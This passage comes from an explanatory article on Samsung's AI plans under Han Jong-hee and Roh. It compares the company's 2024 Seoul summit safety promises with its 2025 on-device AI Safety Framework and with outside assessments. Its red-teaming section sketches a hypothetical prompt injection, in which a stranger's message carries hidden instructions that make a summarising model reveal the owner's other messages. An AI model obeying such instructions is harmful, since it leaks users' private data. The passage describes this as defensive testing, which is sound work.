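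He also expected Home AI to help Samsung's profits recover. The company had just estimated its operating profit for the last quarter of 2024 at 6.5 trillion won, below the nearly 8 trillion analysts had expected. Home AI could have made only a modest difference, because televisions and appliances earned little of Samsung's profit. Chips mattered far more, and at his last shareholders' meeting Han apologised that Samsung had failed to respond properly to the fast-changing market for AI chips, according to Benzinga's *삼성전자 AI 실수에 대해 다시 한번 사과*.

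Some of the plan was taking years. Samsung first exhibited Ballie, a ball-shaped robot that rolls around the house and projects pictures on the walls, in 2020. It brought Ballie back with generative AI in 2024, when Han called it an early step towards intelligent robots that live alongside people. In January 2025 Yong Seok-woo, the head of televisions, said Ballie would go on sale in South Korea and the United States around May or June, according to Asia Business Daily's *If New Technologies Are Flexibly Integrated, There Is a Winning Chance* (2025). Han was already talking about the second and third generations, but he died before the first went on sale.

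### What Roh kept and changed

Samsung kept Han's plan for the home after his death. At IFA in September 2025 it presented an "AI Home", again emphasizing security and saving energy. In January 2026 Roh, by then co-CEO, introduced a new slogan at CES, "Companion to AI Living".

Roh (2026) argued in *Successful AI Will Be Simply a Part of Life*, published in The Wall Street Journal on 20 January 2026, that AI should become like infrastructure, which people rely on without having to think about it. He wrote that the best AI "often stays in the background" and that it should be simple enough to use without learning how. Much of this resembles Han's thinking. Like Han, Roh wanted companies to build in privacy and security from the start.

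Roh paid more attention than Han to whether AI gets things right. Han had talked mostly about connecting devices and protecting them from intruders. Roh's first example was translation, which isn't much use if it works in a few major languages but fails with dialects and accents. He pointed out that the resulting misunderstandings have real consequences. He also took people's reluctance to use AI more seriously than Han did. If they feel they must give up control of their messages, photos or health data, he wrote, holding back is "a rational response to risk".

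Roh, like Han, did not speak of severe risks. He looked ahead to agentic AI, which carries out whole tasks instead of only answering questions, and welcomed it as a way to handle routine actions without the user constantly stepping in. This takes Han's goal of automation much further. An assistant that can place an order or send a message may make a mistake before its owner notices, and Roh proposed no particular safeguard against that.

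## What did Samsung promise on AI safety in his tenure, and what did it deliver?

Samsung made two voluntary promises on AI safety in May 2024. On 21 May it joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which concern severe risks from the most advanced models. On 22 May it joined the Seoul AI Business Pledge, a more general statement on responsible AI. Nine months later it published a safety framework for the AI in its devices. The framework fits the Business Pledge fairly well, but it has no risk thresholds or conditions for halting a model, which were central to the Frontier Commitments.

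### The Frontier Commitments of 21 May

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier Commitments on the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies agreed to them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Korean internet company Naver, and four more joined later. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an archive of AI policy documents. Each company undertook to:

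1. assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, where appropriate, before and during training;
2. set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it chose them;
3. say how its safeguards would keep risks below those thresholds;
4. set out what it would do if a model reached a threshold, and not develop or deploy the model at all if no safeguard could bring the risk down;
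5. publish a framework on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

OpenAI's thresholds show what the second and fourth duties mean in practice. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, quotes them in the December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A model reaches one of these thresholds if it could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI will not deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Outsiders can dispute where OpenAI set the threshold, but they know that it exists and what should happen when a model reaches it.

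Samsung's best defence is that the commitments apply only to frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

### The Business Pledge of 22 May

Fourteen companies, six of them Korean, joined the Business Pledge at a side event of the summit, and Cisco followed in August. In the *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), as reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, they promised to adopt internal rules for managing AI risks, which would include looking for weaknesses, using test results while developing a model, and responding to safety incidents. They also promised to share good practice in red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and to work on watermarks and other ways of identifying AI-generated content.

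Much of the rest has little to do with safety. The companies said they would keep investing in AI, help smaller firms, train specialists and offer services to vulnerable people.

The Business Pledge has no thresholds, no promise to halt a model and no deadline for publishing a framework. In it, the companies recognised the Frontier Commitments and said they would work in line with them. But a company could keep nearly all of the pledge without deciding which risks it would refuse to take.

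### Who spoke for Samsung

Lee Jae-yong, the executive chairman, gave Samsung's speech at the summit by video on 21 May. He called AI a unique opportunity to use technology for good and added that "it is also essential that we do it responsibly", according to The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024). He wanted a global discussion on minimising misuse. The Asia Business Daily's *JY Attending AI Seoul Summit* adds that he described Samsung's low-power chips, its education programmes for young people and its efforts to reduce technological inequality. Neither newspaper reports him discussing risk thresholds or what Samsung would do if one of its own models were dangerous.

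No public record shows who agreed to either promise on Samsung's behalf. The published texts list the companies but not the people who signed for them. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), quotes people from 13 of the 16 companies, but nobody from Samsung, Naver or the French developer Mistral AI. The Korean science minister announced the Business Pledge with company representatives, but The Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development* does not name them.

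No public evidence links Han to either promise, though he may well have approved both. He became Samsung's only formal chief executive on the day the company made the first one.

A few weeks later, he and Jun Young-hyun signed the opening message of Samsung's sustainability report (2024), which does not mention AI. The message covers climate targets, recycled plastic, water, human rights and a confectionery business that employs people with disabilities. AI was also not among the 13 main topics that Samsung assessed for the report, although information security and product safety could each include part of it. Samsung had surveyed employees, customers and others about those topics in March, before the summit.

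This omission is only weak evidence of what Han thought, because sustainability reports deal mostly with the environment and working conditions, and he often talked about AI elsewhere. Still, he was addressing shareholders and customers about the company's responsibilities just after Samsung had accepted new ones.

### What Samsung published

Samsung announced its *AI Safety Framework* in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit. The five-page document covers on-device AI and carries no executive's name. Samsung's stated concerns are users' privacy, the reliability of its AI and malicious attacks.

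The process starts before data collection, when staff specify the data they need and assess its quality and risks. They then monitor the collection, check the data, keep records and register the dataset. They use a "data card" to track each dataset afterwards. Models have similar cards, a checklist of safety principles, and an assessment of fairness, transparency and accountability.

Next, Samsung tests each model on public safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of prompts with a method of scoring the answers. To measure toxicity, for example, testers might give the model hundreds of prompts likely to provoke abuse and count the abusive replies. Samsung also tests for bias and truthfulness, and compares its model's results with those of reference models. Because Samsung gives no pass mark, the comparison can show whether its model did better or worse than another, but not whether it is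 safe enough.

Evaluation and red teaming have four phases. Samsung gives no example, but a phone feature that summarises messages would be a natural thing to test.

1. **Planning.** The testers and developers identify possible threats and decide what to test. A stranger might, for instance, send a message with hidden instructions that cause the model to reveal the owner's other messages.
2. **Analysis and design.** The team assesses the risks, chooses benchmarks and designs hostile tests. Here it would write many versions of the malicious message.
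3. **Evaluation and testing.** Testers run the attacks by hand and automatically, in an isolated environment so that they can't disrupt the real service. They send interim reports to the developers.
4. **Operation and maintenance.** After the final report, the developers choose a remedy, such as retraining the model or deploying a safer one. The evaluation team then tests again to check that the weakness has gone.

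This is a sensible way to test a consumer product. The second round of testing is especially useful because a fix can fail or cause a new problem. The procedure also addresses mistakes AI can make without an attacker, which Han rarely discussed in public, but it covers only part of what Samsung had agreed to in Seoul.

| Frontier Commitments | Samsung's framework |
|---|---|
| Assess severe risks | Tests for toxicity, bias, untruthfulness and security weaknesses; no mention of weapons, large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control |
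| Set risk thresholds and explain them | None |
| Say how safeguards will keep risks below the thresholds | Suggests retraining or a safer model, with no threshold to measure the result against |
| Halt a model if its risks stay too high | No condition for halting |
| Keep improving risk assessment and safeguards | Updates its processes as laws and regulations change |
| Assign responsibility inside the company | AI Strategy Team, working with other departments |
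| Publish a framework before the Paris summit | Published, for on-device AI |
| Explain what part outsiders play | No outside role described |

Deploying a safer model means holding back the one that failed, so Samsung's developers can stop a bad model. The framework doesn't specify when they must do so, or who could overrule them if a product launch was close.

### How outsiders judged it

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published policies and six companies that had agreed to the Frontier Commitments without publishing anything. Samsung is in neither group, but METR notes separately that the company "has published an on-device AI Safety Framework". Earlier, in a footnote to the March 2025 edition of its comparison, METR had described the Samsung and IBM documents as "similar" to the twelve policies and as responses to the Frontier Commitments.

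The lack of thresholds can't be the only reason METR left Samsung out, because three of the twelve policies it included, those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, have none either. Cohere's also has no conditions for halting. METR doesn't explain its decision, but its wording suggests that the restriction to devices mattered.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) is harsher. It counts eight of twenty companies as having failed to honour their commitment to publish a framework, though the passage does not single out Samsung. METR lists only six companies that published nothing. Adding Samsung and IBM brings the total to eight, so the paper apparently did not count Samsung's framework as keeping the promise.

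*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve policies that METR covered against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It did not assess Samsung or list it among the companies that had failed to publish a policy. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Samsung did not meet the standard, but most of the companies credited with meeting it scored poorly.

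The Midas Project, an American watchdog, graded all sixteen original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. The Midas Project (2025) announced on 19 February that ten had not fully kept the promise and that six had received an F. None earned more than a B-. The announcement named Meta, xAI and Mistral among those that fell short, but gave no grade for Samsung. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for digital technology, divides the tracker's results into six companies that kept the promise, four that partly kept it and six that did not, but does not identify Samsung's group.

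### Samsung's best reply

Samsung could argue that the Frontier Commitments never applied to its models. Its on-device models are far less capable than the most advanced ones, and the larger models behind some Galaxy features come from partners. On this reading, Samsung had nothing to set thresholds for, and it did more than it had to by publishing a framework for its devices.

This argument is persuasive for the devices themselves. A small model that suggests recipes is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, and a household benefits more from tests of whether a device leaks private messages than from a policy on biological threats.

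A lack of frontier models wouldn't explain why Samsung joined the commitments. If it had none, it could have said so and added what it would do if it built one. METR has drafted an example framework for developers whose models are below the frontier. Naver, which joined both promises alongside Samsung, published a policy that covers loss of control and misuse such as biochemical weapons, and sets conditions for halting deployment. Stelling and colleagues gave the policy only 10%, but Naver at least addressed the subject. Samsung also had some reason to prepare for bigger systems, because it had its Gauss models and was planning data centres.

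On its web page *Implementing our AI Ethics Principles*, last updated on 26 June 2026, Samsung presents the framework as fulfilling its commitments under the Business Pledge. The page describes the summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris but does not mention the Frontier Commitments.

The framework does quite well against the Business Pledge, since it includes the internal rules, regular evaluation and red teaming that the companies had promised. Samsung met the Paris deadline set by the Frontier Commitments with this document, but its contents mostly address the Business Pledge.

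### Who oversees AI inside the company

Samsung's *AI Ethics Principles* are fairness, transparency and accountability. Since 2024, the company has required all employees to take AI ethics training. Its AI Governance Council, which includes the AI Strategy Team, Samsung Research, the compliance team and other departments, supports and oversees AI development. The council reports important issues to an AI Strategy Committee "chaired by the CEO".

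Samsung does not say when that committee began or name its chairman. The title it gives for the chairman is ambiguous, because Samsung again had two chief executives when it last updated the page. Han could have chaired the committee if it existed before March 2025, but this evidence is not enough to credit him with it.

Samsung says its home-appliance business, which Han still headed when he died, was certified in 2023 under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and was the first in Korea to receive the certification. The certificate covers how the business manages security, fairness, transparency and data quality from planning to disposal. Like the later framework, it concerns the ordinary risks of household products.

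Ranking Digital Rights, which scores technology companies on their human-rights policies, gave Samsung 28% for what it had disclosed by then and ranked it 12th of 14 companies in its 2025 assessment, *Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd*. It praised Samsung as the only company that had unambiguously based its AI principles on international human-rights standards. But it found no evidence that Samsung checked how its algorithms might harm people's rights, and no operational policies for developing or using them.

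The assessment covered policies in force on 1 August 2024, so Samsung's framework came too late to be included. The framework would have addressed part of the second criticism, because it describes how staff test and document models, but it has no procedure specifically for assessing effects on human rights. Ranking Digital Rights also evaluated only Samsung's version of Android, not its televisions or appliances.

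Its report does mention a controversy over Samsung's smart TVs. In late 2024 researchers found that they contained tracking technology similar to Shazam, the app that identifies a song from a short recording, with unclear ways to opt out. Han usually defined safe AI in terms of security and privacy. Samsung's privacy policies did improve more than any other company's in the index, but they still ranked only ninth, and Samsung published nothing about how it handled governments' demands for user data. This was a more immediate failing than the missing thresholds, because Samsung wanted to learn when people slept and who was at home.

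### Samsung's position in 2026

By June 2026 Samsung had made AI ethics more visible in its reporting. Its sustainability report (2026) has a separate section on the subject and lists the AI Governance Council among the bodies that deal with social issues. In their opening message, Roh and Jun described AI as a source of chip demand and higher productivity but did not discuss its risks. Han and Jun's message two years earlier had not mentioned AI.

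The company's ethics page now also describes tests for misuse, leaks of personal data and "dangerous information". The last could include instructions for making a weapon, which would bring Samsung's testing closer to the severe risks discussed in Seoul. But the page still sets no threshold and gives no condition for halting a model.

Companies that had gone further were by then retreating. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments as their models grew more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic ranked first in the institute's index with a C+. Written thresholds evidently don't bind a company that can rewrite them, but they let outsiders see when it does.
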